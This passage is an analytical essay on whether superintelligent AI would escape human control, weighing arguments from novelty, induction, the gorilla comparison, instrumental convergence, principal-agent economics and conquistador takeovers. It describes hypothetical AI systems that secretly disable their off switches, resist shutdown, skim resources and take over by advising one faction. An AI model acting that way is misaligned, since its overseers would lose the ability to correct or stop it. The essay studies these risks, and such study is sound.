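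The estimates are more useful for checking whether a decision depends on the disagreement. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of its current level. If the risk is 20%, as the concerned group estimates, the rule would save 16 million of the eight billion people alive, on average. If it is 0.12%, as the skeptics estimate, the rule would save 96,000. Both groups should support it unless it is extremely expensive or does harm of its own. One skeptic in the project made a similar point, saying that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. But if the risk is one in a million, the rule would save only 80 people, so someone who believes that estimate could reasonably object.

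But when enough lives are at stake, almost any precaution can look worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious of a policy justified only by a tiny chance of an enormous loss. It applies less to an estimate like 20%, though that estimate may be badly wrong.

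The disagreement matters a great deal for more drastic measures. Suppose a long worldwide halt to AI development would halve the risk of extinction but delay medical discoveries that could have saved 50 million people. Counting only people alive today, the halt would be expected to save more lives than it lost if the risk were above 1.25%. The concerned group's estimate of 20% is far above that threshold, and the skeptics' 0.12% is far below it. Narayanan and Kapoor would also dispute the assumption that a halt would reduce the risk, and no track record can settle that either.

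## How does the argument from greater intelligence to loss of control run?

Since the first computers, people have worried that machines more intelligent than humans would take control from them. The concerned group's comparison with the large mammals that humans wiped out is one version of this worry. The best-known statements of the worry mix four separate arguments, which support conclusions of very different strength.

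### The main statements

Turing discussed the danger in two BBC talks in 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May, he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. People might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, but would still feel humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He sounded more worried in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on the discussion programme The '51 Society. He said machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another (reprinted in *Quotes*, by the campaign group PauseAI). He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, but he didn't explain why they would want it.

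I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described how machines might become far more intelligent than people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

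People who quote Good usually drop this proviso, as Gizmodo points out. They also drop the paper's opening sentence, in which he claimed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. The proviso is hard to meet, because people would have to know that the machine was docile before they could trust its advice on how to control it. Good had written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion could lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1998 he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because competition between countries would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

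Good's intelligence explosion became the starting point for later work, including Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added a comparison with gorillas in his book *Superintelligence*. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their fate now depends more on humans than on themselves, because humans are more intelligent. In the same way, according to the Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of humanity would come to depend on what a superintelligence does.

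Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He pointed out that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the line that led to humans, which brings the comparison closer to people building AI. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes him as asking whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

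Hinton also asked on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 how many examples there are of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. ZME Science reports that the only one he could think of was a baby controlling its mother. He has since narrowed the question. On the podcast Big Technology, he asked about a "much smarter thing" and a "much less smart thing", and the host, Alex Kantrowitz, answered "Zero", according to Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. Adding "much" excludes cases where the gap is small, such as a boss whose employee is slightly cleverer.

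Yudkowsky and Soares reach the most pessimistic conclusion in their 2025 book. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as its developers want, but nobody chooses the goals it ends up with. They expect a superintelligence built this way to pursue goals that have little to do with human welfare, to use the resources people need, and to win any conflict over them.

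### Four arguments

When Hinton told Newsnight that people have "never created beings that may soon be smarter than us", he was arguing from novelty:

1. People have never had to control anything more intelligent than themselves.
2. They can be confident of succeeding at something new only if they have a well-tested theory of it or can afford to fail and try again.
3. They have no such theory for superintelligence, and may not be able to try again after losing control of one.
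4. So nobody has good grounds for confidence that people would keep control.

The engineers who first landed people on the Moon had no precedent either, but they had a reliable theory of motion and could crash uncrewed spacecraft while they learned. But if AI takes over, Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026, "you don't get a second chance", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. This argument concerns only what people are justified in believing beforehand, so its conclusion would still have been correct if control later turned out to be easy.

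Hinton's request for examples is an argument from induction, which extends a pattern in known cases to a new one:

1. In almost all known cases with a large intelligence gap, the less intelligent party does not control the more intelligent one.
2. A pattern that holds in almost all known cases will probably hold in the next case of the same kind.
3. People and a superintelligence would be a case of the same kind.
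4. So people would probably not control a superintelligence.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Good (1962) recalled that most scientists had once denied that intelligent machines were feasible, by what he called "biological induction". Presumably, they concluded that only living things could think because every thinking thing they knew of was alive. That pattern was no guide to what computers could do.

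On Radio 4, Hinton said that people had never had to deal with anything more intelligent than themselves, and then asked for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. These two arguments are in tension, because if nothing like superintelligence has existed before, past cases are weak evidence for or against people being able to control it. Past cases are a good guide only if the situation is less new than the first argument assumes.

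A person can still accept a weaker version of each. Suppose someone thinks humans have a 5% chance of keeping control if superintelligence resembles the known cases, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If she is 90% sure that it does, her overall estimate is 9.5%. If she is only 20% sure, it is 41%. The less she thinks superintelligence resembles the known cases, the more her estimate depends on the 50% figure, for which she has no evidence.

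Bostrom's gorillas could be one more case for the induction, but he also gives a cause, which makes his comparison with other species a separate argument:

1. Humans have power over gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
2. Their intelligence brought this power through language, technology and complex societies, with each generation building on the last.
3. A superintelligence would have the same kind of advantage over humans.
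4. So the fate of humanity would depend more on the superintelligence than on humans.

One well-understood case can be better evidence than a long list of cases, if Bostrom is right about its cause. Hinton offers some support from the industrial revolution. In the Radio 4 interview reported by Wylie (2024) in *Regulations needed to stop AI being used for ‘bad things’*, he said that machines stronger than people never had a chance of taking over, "because we had the intelligence". But steam engines also had no aims of their own, which explains equally well why people kept control of them.

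Even if the comparison holds, it shows only that humans would be dependent on the more intelligent system. People have brought gorillas close to extinction, mainly by hunting them and clearing their forests, but have also set up reserves to protect them, and gorillas had no say in either. The weaker species' fate depends on what the stronger one wants. According to his publisher's summary, Bostrom likewise holds that human survival would depend on the superintelligence's goals.

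The argument from strategy deals with those goals directly:

1. A superintelligence will have aims that conflict with people's efforts to direct, correct or stop it.
2. It will plan better than people do, and will be better at predicting what they will do.
3. It will have the means to carry out its plans.
4. An agent with these advantages will foresee people's countermeasures and defeat them.
5. So people will not keep control.

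Hinton illustrates this with a group of three-year-olds who are in charge. He told LBC that an adult could get them to give up power by promising free candy for a week. The children would lose control because they can't see where the offer leads. Russell (2019) described a similar advantage in the New York Times, where he worried less about a robot that hates humans than about machines that use more information and look further into the future than people can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to chess. An ordinary player can be sure of losing to the best program without knowing which moves will beat him, and they think people can likewise expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how.

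The argument from strategy doesn't rely on past cases, so it is no weaker if superintelligence is entirely new. But it requires more assumptions than the other arguments, and the first, about conflicting aims, needs its own argument.

### Why aims might conflict

The usual argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom later named it. Suppose one AI system aims to cure a disease, another to run a railway, and a third to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Each will achieve more if it keeps running, gets more computers and keeps its present goal. People control the electricity and the computers, and may want to change the goals, so all three systems have a reason to evade human control, even if none is hostile to people. In another remark on PauseAI's page,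 Hinton says that an effective system has to set its own subgoals, and that one subgoal that helps with almost any goal is to "get more control".

Greater intelligence can give a system a reason to disable its off switch, because it makes the attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running, and there is a 30% chance that people will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of reaching the goal is 63% (0.7 × 0.9). It could try to disable the switch secretly, but people will shut it down at once if they catch it. If it has a 50% chance of disabling the switch without being caught, its chance of reaching the goal is 45%, so it does better by leaving the switch alone. If it has a 95% chance, its chance of reaching the goal is 85.5%, so it has a reason to disable the switch.

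The result of the calculation is the same for any goal. A highly intelligent system could therefore resist people when a weaker system with the same goal would cooperate, so the good behavior of today's systems would be poor evidence of how later ones will behave.

But a system can have a reason to do something and still not do it. The thesis fits best when a system pursues a goal for a long time and has few other goals. A program that has to translate one page in the next minute would gain almost nothing from more computers. Some goals, such as doing only what its users would approve of, also give a system a reason not to resist. Developers might be able to build such systems on purpose, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it because they think nobody can yet choose the goals a system acquires in training.

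Mind Revolution goes further, arguing that even an AI trained to care about people would end up putting its own survival first. Its reason is that caring would be a preference added in training, whereas self-preservation is a conclusion the AI would reach by itself. This gets the thesis backwards, because the AI would want to survive only as a means to its final goal. If that goal really was people's welfare, the AI would have no reason to keep running once its survival was bad for them. The difficult part is giving the AI that goal.

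### What the short versions leave out

Someone who argues from greater intelligence alone assumes that the AI's aims will conflict with people's, but such a conflict isn't inevitable. Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be more intelligent than people but would only make predictions and give advice. If it has no aims of its own, it has nothing to gain from deceiving the people who ask it questions. One doubt is that others could build the same abilities into a system that acts, because it would be more useful to them.

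The short versions also leave out how the system would act. According to NDTV Profit, Hinton told Newsnight that it could design biological and computer viruses and carry out cyberattacks. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that superintelligent machines in conflict with humanity could take over simple killer robots and run them as parts of a global control system, although he doesn't see such robots as the main existential risk. A system on an isolated computer would have far fewer means, but it could still persuade the people who read its answers, as the adult in Hinton's analogy wins over the three-year-olds using only words.

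They also leave out any lasting advantage that people might build in beforehand. A grandmaster who starts without a queen will usually lose to a decent club player, so better planning can only partly make up for a bad position. People will choose a superintelligence's starting position, an opportunity gorillas never had. As Bostrom himself writes, "we get to make the first move". But the advantage would have to last to be useful. A system that designs its own successors might remove it, or people might have to win it again with each new generation.

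### Impossible, unlikely or not assured

The strongest conclusion people draw is that humans cannot control a superintelligence, however carefully they build it. A weaker one is that humans are unlikely to control it unless they design it specifically to be controllable. The weakest is that control is not assured, which leaves open how likely control is.

Yampolskiy comes closest to calling control impossible, and he relies partly on claims of mathematical impossibility. None of the four arguments shows by itself that control is impossible. The argument from novelty shows at most that control is not assured, and the argument from induction shows at most that it is unlikely. The comparison with gorillas implies that humans would depend on the superintelligence, but it doesn't establish what the superintelligence would want. The argument from strategy could make loss of control almost certain,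 but only if people neither prevent the conflict of aims nor keep an advantage, and special design is meant to do one or the other.

Russell holds the middle view, though the Cato Institute's review of his book might suggest otherwise. It reports him as saying that people could not keep a working off switch, because a machine would know that it can't complete its objective once it is switched off. Russell means this about machines built in the usual way, with a fixed objective. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, which he expects to be easier to control and more willing to defer to people.

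A small example shows why uncertainty could help. Suppose a machine thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units to people and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead would be worth −2 on average, and doing nothing would be worth 0. If the machine lets a person who knows the right answer decide whether to switch it off, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 6 on average. The machine therefore has a reason to let people control the switch. It loses this reason if it becomes certain about what people want, and the reason is weaker if people often make the wrong choice, as a superintelligence might well think they do.

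Yudkowsky and Soares also hold a version of the middle view, since they think loss of control is nearly certain with present methods but not with every possible method. They want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, partly to give people time to find better methods. Bostrom is less certain that people would lose control. His former institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, described a superintelligence as "possibly beyond our control", which by itself means only that control is not assured. But much of his book is about the work people would have to do before a superintelligence exists, so he seems closer to Russell than that phrase suggests.

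Good's 1965 proviso fits the weakest conclusion, because he made everything depend on the machine being docile without saying how likely that was. Turing's view is harder to classify. In one talk he expected machines to take control, but in the other he considered turning off the power, so he evidently didn't think control was impossible.

Hinton takes different positions on control and survival. His remark on Newsnight, "We don't know what's going to happen", supports only the conclusion that control is not assured. But he sounds close to giving up on control once a superintelligence wants to be rid of people. According to the Israeli news site Srugim, he told CNN that if the gap were like the one between humans and chickens, the question would no longer be how to stop it, only how to keep it from wanting to get rid of people. On the One Decision podcast he called a benevolent superintelligence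 "the only hope". Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that in November 2026 Hinton was still saying people could do many things to prevent extinction. His hope of preventing it rests mainly on alignment rather than on control.

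## Does the argument prove too much?

Philosophers say that an argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. Critics make this charge against the argument from greater intelligence. If a gap in intelligence were enough to end control, they say, it would already have ended control in many places where control plainly persists. Ministers direct scientists much cleverer than they are, and shareholders dismiss managers who know far more about the business. In steps, the objection is short:

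1. If an intelligence gap is enough by itself to end control, no less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one.
2. Some less intelligent parties do control more intelligent ones.
3. So an intelligence gap is not enough by itself.

One genuine case of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one would refute the claim that this never happens, but few people make that claim. Hinton asks for examples because he thinks they are rare, and a few exceptions would not refute the claim that control rarely survives a large gap in intelligence. To count against that weaker claim, a case has to resemble the one people fear. The gap must be large, the two sides' aims must conflict, and the less intelligent side must still get its way when the other resists. A boss with a slightly cleverer and perfectly loyal assistant meets none of these conditions.

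### Corporations

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, raised the hardest case for defenders of the argument. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she replaced the AI systems in the usual argument for extinction with corporations, and nearly every step still works. A large company pursues goals and can do things far beyond any individual, such as designing an airliner. Its goal might be to maximize revenue, which isn't what people in general want, and nobody knows how to give it a goal that covers everything people care about. Money and influence help with almost any goal, so it seeks both. By this reasoning, corporations would take control of the future from humans, either suddenly or by slowly accumulating resources. Corporations do cause serious problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity.

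Grace anticipates three answers: the people inside a corporation may be able to restrain it, it may not be smart enough, or it may not pursue its goals consistently enough. Any of these may be right, but each adds a condition that the original argument left out. For example, someone who says that corporations are safe because they consist of people has to show that AI systems will lack any comparable restraint.

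Two researchers who replied to Grace at length argue that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. It employs a tiny share of humanity (even Walmart, the largest private employer, employs only about one person in 4,000), its employees share its aims only in part, and they are hard to coordinate. The researchers expect AI systems to scale much further. They also changed the claim under discussion. Grace had doubted that a system somewhat more capable than the best human could overpower everyone, but they argue that people will keep building more capable systems, because of competition and because they want help with problems they can't solve themselves, until one can overpower everyone.

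One of their readers objected that the level of ability needed for a takeover will keep rising, because people will get better at controlling AI systems and can use some of them to watch the others. The reader compared this to the history of weapons, in which a modern soldier is far more dangerous than one with a sword but still can't take over a country alone, because other soldiers have the same weapons and people who plan a coup can't easily trust one another. One of the two researchers conceded that their reply hadn't dealt with this well, but expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to manage it. The disagreement then depends on whether AI systems would restrain one another or join forces, and the comparison with corporations can't settle that.

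Corporations may also be the wrong organizations to look at. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a short reply to Grace, points out that the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have seized enough power to bring disaster on huge numbers of people. They also restrain companies, for example by not letting them own nuclear weapons. Corporations may therefore have a mild record partly because governments restrain them. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, so their history doesn't clearly support either side. But the fact that governments restrain corporations weakens Grace's comparison, because people would have to create whatever would restrain a superintelligence.

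### Cats, emus and the wish to rule

Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, made fun of the argument in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said that Stephen Hawking could never get his cat into a carrier if the cat didn't want to go, however well he understood cats. Hawking was disabled, but Ceglowski thought this made the comparison fairer, because an AI system would start out on a server with no body and would have to talk people into things. Einstein could have grabbed the cat, he said, but that would have taken muscle rather than intelligence, and the cat could have fought back. His last animal example was from 1932, when Australian soldiers attacked emus with machine guns to protect farmers' crops, but the birds scattered and most of them got away.

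These stories show that the cleverer side doesn't always get what it wants, but not that the less clever side is in control. Owners decide what a cat eats and whether it can breed. After the soldiers gave up on the emus, the authorities offered a bounty for each bird, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. People are also easier to manipulate than cats in one respect, since nobody can bribe or threaten a cat with words. Ceglowski answered that a mind far more intelligent than ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. That was more plausible in 2016 than it is now, because today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

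Ceglowski also uses a former roommate to argue that intelligence doesn't have to come with ambition. The roommate was the smartest person Ceglowski had ever met, and he spent his days smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. LeCun and Pinker make the same point more seriously. LeCun traces the wish to dominate to humans' past as a social species with hierarchies, and says that the people who lead others are usually not the smartest. Pinker thinks people confuse intelligence with ambition because natural selection, which is competitive, gave humans both, but engineers could build intelligence without ambition.

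A wish to rule doesn't follow from intelligence, but the strongest reason to expect a conflict of aims is instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume such a wish.

Grace offers some evidence for LeCun's claim about who rules. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a modest difference. Elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. These examples show that money, allies and social standing can outweigh a difference in intelligence, at least when the difference is small. Grace also notes that elephants don't rule gnats, which shows that intelligence brings no power over creatures one has no reason to fight.

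### Case by case

Hinton's one example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, is really an example of alignment. The mother is far more capable than the baby, yet she feeds it at three in the morning even when she wants to sleep. But the baby doesn't control her in the strict sense, because it could do nothing except cry if she walked away, and she makes nearly every decision about its life. It is safe because she cares about it, and because relatives and the law would probably step in if she didn't.

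Some parasites come closer to control. A Guinea worm grows inside a person for about a year and then causes a burning blister, usually on the leg. Many people put the leg in water to ease the pain, and the worm releases its larvae there. The worm has no plan, but natural selection has given it a way to make a far more intelligent host act against human interests. This worked until people understood it and health workers taught them to filter their drinking water and keep infected legs out of ponds. Cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 14 in 2023, although there is still no vaccine or cure. A superintelligence that wanted to escape human control would presumably also study how that control worked and look for an easy way around it.

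People who worry about AI often cite human evolution as a case of lost control, but it is better evidence about alignment. Natural selection gave humans a desire for sex because sex led to children. Humans then became intelligent enough to invent contraception, and in more than half of all countries women now have too few children to keep the population steady without immigration. This shows that a creature can keep a desire and drop the result that the desire used to produce. It is weaker evidence about control because evolution isn't an agent, so it never had control to lose. It couldn't watch what people were doing and step in, as an engineer can.

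States control citizens who are much more intelligent than any official, but a state isn't the less capable party, because it has police, money and the combined intelligence of everyone who works for it. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project still took about 100,000 people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of his time, worked on it. She also compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he inherits what millions of people discovered and can trade with millions more. A single AI system somewhat more intelligent than humans would be in the position of a gifted citizen, but a large number of systems that shared everything they learned might be more like a state.

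Rulers and their advisers are a harder case, because advisers often know more and want the ruler's power for themselves. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who has to choose ministers to run the kingdom. He suspects that the child would be better off, on average, with more capable ministers.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* with examples of rulers whose agents turned on them. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his protector took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, king of Ayutthaya in present-day Thailand, was ten when his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong also cited the Guangxu Emperor of China, who was already 27 when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest.

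A reader complained that Armstrong had picked his examples from a list of child rulers who lost their thrones. It would be more useful to compare how often advisers deposed child rulers with how often they deposed adult ones. If the rates were about the same, the larger gap in judgment between a child and his advisers would not have made delegation more dangerous. Nobody in the discussion had the figures, but the examples still show that an adviser can take everything from a ruler, which Hanson's economic argument makes easy to overlook.

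### What a better-informed agent can take

Economists have studied shareholders and managers in much more detail. They call the person who delegates a task the *principal* and the person who carries it out the *agent*. The agent usually knows things the principal doesn't, such as how hard the agent is working. The extra pay the agent can get because of this is called an *agency rent*.

Suppose that careful work by a manager raises a project's chance of success from 40% to 80%, that success is worth 100 to the owner, and that the extra effort costs the manager 10. If the owner could watch him work, she would pay him 10 for the effort and keep 70 on average. If she can see only whether the project succeeds, she has to offer a success bonus of at least 25, because careful work raises his chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, and 40% of 25 is 10. With that bonus he gets 20 on average,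 10 to cover his effort and 10 in rent, and she keeps 60. That is still more than the 40 she would keep if she offered no bonus and he was careless.

Suppose careless work would succeed 60% of the time, so the result reveals less about the manager's effort. To get careful work, the owner would have to offer a bonus of 50, which would pay him 40 on average and leave her only 40. She would do better to offer no bonus and accept the 60 she gets from careless work. The manager can't take more than the owner would lose by refusing the deal, however clever he is.

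Hanson relies on results like this. Economists usually assume that agents reason perfectly, so in his view they have already studied infinitely smart agents, and they typically find modest losses. They have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisier, and when agents can easily coordinate, but they haven't found that it gets harder when agents are smarter, all else equal. He was criticizing Paul Christiano's scenario in which AI systems slowly gain influence until people can no longer take it back. Hanson thought this would require agency rents far larger than any in the economic literature.

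Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, consulted several economists and concluded that we can learn little from the literature about agents that are smarter than their principals. The models almost always assume that the principal reasons at least as well as the agent. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational one. Hanson said in a discussion that such models exist and don't show huge rents. A reader asked him which models he meant and searched the five review articles he had cited, but found none. Economists have hardly studied whether smarter agents are more dangerous to less intelligent principals, so their not having found this is little evidence that they aren't.

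The models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. In the example, the manager can be careful or careless, but he can't secretly sell the factory. If he could, the owner might lose far more than 10. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it would be easy to write a model in which the principal rewards a fall in carbon dioxide but overlooks a chemical reaction that achieves it by killing everyone. Economists rarely write such models because the result follows immediately from the assumptions. The main question about AI is whether people would overlook a catastrophic option, and a model that assumes the answer can't help settle it. LeCun thinks simple terms in a system's objective would rule out harmful actions, and these models can't show whether he is right.

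Most of the models also assume that a court will enforce any contract. Carlier and Davidson think this is reasonable for AI systems about as intelligent as people, or where other powerful AI systems enforce the contracts, but not where an AI system is too powerful for people and their institutions to punish. The assumption probably suits today's commercial AI agents fairly well. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the economic theory of agency and agency law to software that works as a personal assistant or virtual coworker. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

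Finally, the models measure what an agent takes while doing the job, not what he does with it later. If he spends his wages on a gun and then shoots the principal, the loss doesn't count as an agency rent. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, because AI systems could build up wealth until they had more influence over the future than people did. Suppose AI systems manage all of humanity's wealth, skim off 1% of what people own each year, and never spend it. If both sides' wealth otherwise grows at the same rate, people will own just under half of the total after 70 years. They might still be much richer than today, so they wouldn't have a strong reason in any single year to end the arrangement.

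Grace's essay contains a good reply to this scenario. AI systems may never own anything or grow rich, because the companies that run them will keep the proceeds. Carlier and Davidson answer that an AI system might take its rent in computing power, which would be harder to notice than money. They also expect competition to push rents down, since an owner can copy an AI system far more easily than train a new manager. This would require the copies to compete rather than cooperate.

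### Why control lasts among people

Defenders of the argument from intelligence give three reasons why people can usually keep control of someone cleverer than themselves: the gaps in intelligence among people are small, people depend on one another, and many others of about equal ability enforce the rules.

Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, treats the difference between a village idiot and Einstein as tiny compared with the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, we can learn little from politicians and professors about what a large gap would do. Grace disagrees that human gaps are small. She estimates that the best and worst chess players differ by about 2,000 Elo points, and that an amateur and someone who moves at random differ by between 400 and 2,800. A player who trails by 2,000 points can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. But chess is only one skill,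 and nobody leads everyone else by that much at everything.

Her example also helps explain why the same gap matters less outside chess. Chess players start with equal forces, take turns and can't call for help. A grandmaster who wants to take over a company starts with no shares, and the owners can ask lawyers and other grandmasters for advice. But Grace's figures show that the weaker side has little chance of winning once such advantages are gone.

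A manager also needs the shareholders' money and, usually, a reputation that will get him his next job. Nobody can run a modern economy alone, so even the cleverest thief needs most people to stay alive and working. An AI system would depend on people too, as long as they ran the power stations and made the chips. That dependence would end if machines could do this work, and companies have a strong reason to build such machines.

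Enforcement seems the most important of the three. Armstrong says Hanson looked only at business, where institutions are strong and can punish an agent who goes too far. In politics, where institutions have often been weaker, agents have taken everything they could. Carlier and Davidson mention leaders whose own guards killed them, and think military security may be a better guide to AI than economics. The guards weren't necessarily smarter than the leaders, but they were armed and close by, and nobody stopped them in time.

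Institutions also work because most police officers, auditors and judges can understand the conduct they examine. If the best accountant in the world commits fraud, other accountants can follow the trail. People might be unable to follow what a superintelligence had done without other AI systems to explain it. So human institutions show that people can control someone more capable than themselves when others of roughly the same ability help enforce the rules. For a superintelligence, those others would have to be AI systems that people could trust.

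### Takeover without an intelligence gap

Pinker wrote that no law makes intelligent agents become ruthless conquistadors. The historical conquistadors are a problem for both sides of the debate, because they took over empires without being more intelligent than the people they conquered.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three such conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, was driven out of the capital, and came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague, and ambushed and captured the emperor at a meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the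 Indian Ocean by 1513. Plague and civil war did not help him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the Europeans also had more experience of conquest and first contact, which made them better at strategy and diplomacy. Readers argued that disease mattered more than he had allowed, so he limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew that limit after reading three long histories.

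In the later talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described a military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so a small force can start with one city and grow. An AI system might do the same by advising one human faction, helping it win, and becoming the real ruler while people still gave the orders in public.

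Kokotajlo's evidence has weaknesses. He had never heard of Afonso when he started writing, and found him because he predicted that a third case would exist and went looking for it, but he was looking for successes. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he said that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He didn't know how many attempts had failed in India. Another participant thought Spanish armor made its wearers almost impossible to hurt, but Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards had switched to Aztec cloth armor because it was nearly as good and more comfortable.

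The local allies are a bigger problem for his comparison. They made up about 98% of Cortés's army, by Kokotajlo's estimate, and many had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans, for example, were old enemies of the Aztecs and kept a favored status under Spanish rule. From their point of view, the war of 1521 was partly a local revolt with foreign help. Still, the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and ended up ruling the region, including the allies.

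The conquests show that a takeover doesn't require an intelligence gap. They don't answer the charge that the argument proves too much, which concerns whether such a gap is enough to end control. Still, people can take only limited comfort from how often control survives among humans, because it sometimes fails even among equals, particularly when the defenders are divided and don't know what the newcomers can do. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* notes that even after hundreds of years it is very hard to say what the emperor Moctezuma should have done about the Spanish. A government facing a superintelligence would have less time and a less familiar opponent.

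### Hinton's AI mothers

In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed a way for people to survive alongside superintelligence. He said developers should stop trying to keep AI submissive, because it would be clever enough to get around them, and should instead try to give it something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. He based the idea on his one example of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

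If the baby doesn't really control its mother, then Hinton's proposal is a plan to live safely without control. He seems to accept this, given his hopes for a benevolent superintelligence. The plan has one advantage over an off switch. A superintelligence that wanted to be rid of people would try to remove any restraint they put on it, but Hinton argued that a caring mother wouldn't want to lose her instinct, because she doesn't want her child to die. Instrumental convergence supports his argument, since a system that really cared about people would have reason to protect that goal when it redesigned itself, just as a system with a harmful goal would have reason to protect its own.

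Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly. She wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to make their own decisions. Even a good mother overrules her child for its own good, but she expects the child to grow up and take over its own life. Humanity might never do that, and people could then be safe and well looked after but disempowered. That is a much smaller hope than the word "mother" suggests, though Hinton would probably say it is better than extinction, and most people would agree.

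LeCun was more sympathetic. He said Hinton's idea was a simplified version of what he himself had been proposing for years. LeCun's proposal is to build AI systems that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within built-in limits such as empathy and submission to humans. But Hinton had just rejected submission as unworkable, so the two men agree less than LeCun's comment suggests.

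The biggest difficulty is creating a maternal instinct in an AI. Evolution produced the instinct over millions of years because mothers who neglected their children left fewer descendants, and it works through hormones, touch and smell. Even so, some parents neglect or kill their children. Developers would have to produce the same care through training, then check that the system hadn't merely learned to act caring while people were watching. Mothers also tend to favor their own children, so a system trained to care for one company's customers or one country's citizens might be dangerous to everyone else.

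### Which arguments survive

The objection defeats the simple inductive argument that the more intelligent party nearly always ends up in control, because shareholders and voters are counterexamples. It does not defeat Hinton's narrower version, about much less intelligent things controlling much more intelligent ones, because no baby, cat or worm keeps control against a determined human. But the narrower version rests on a small and odd set of cases. None of those creatures designed the more intelligent one or could prepare for its arrival, so the pattern is weak evidence about people who can do both.

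The comparison with gorillas works only if it is between humanity and a population of AI systems that learn from one another and can act in the world without asking people first. Humans dominate gorillas because they share and store what they learn, and a single clever AI system wouldn't automatically have that advantage over all of humanity.

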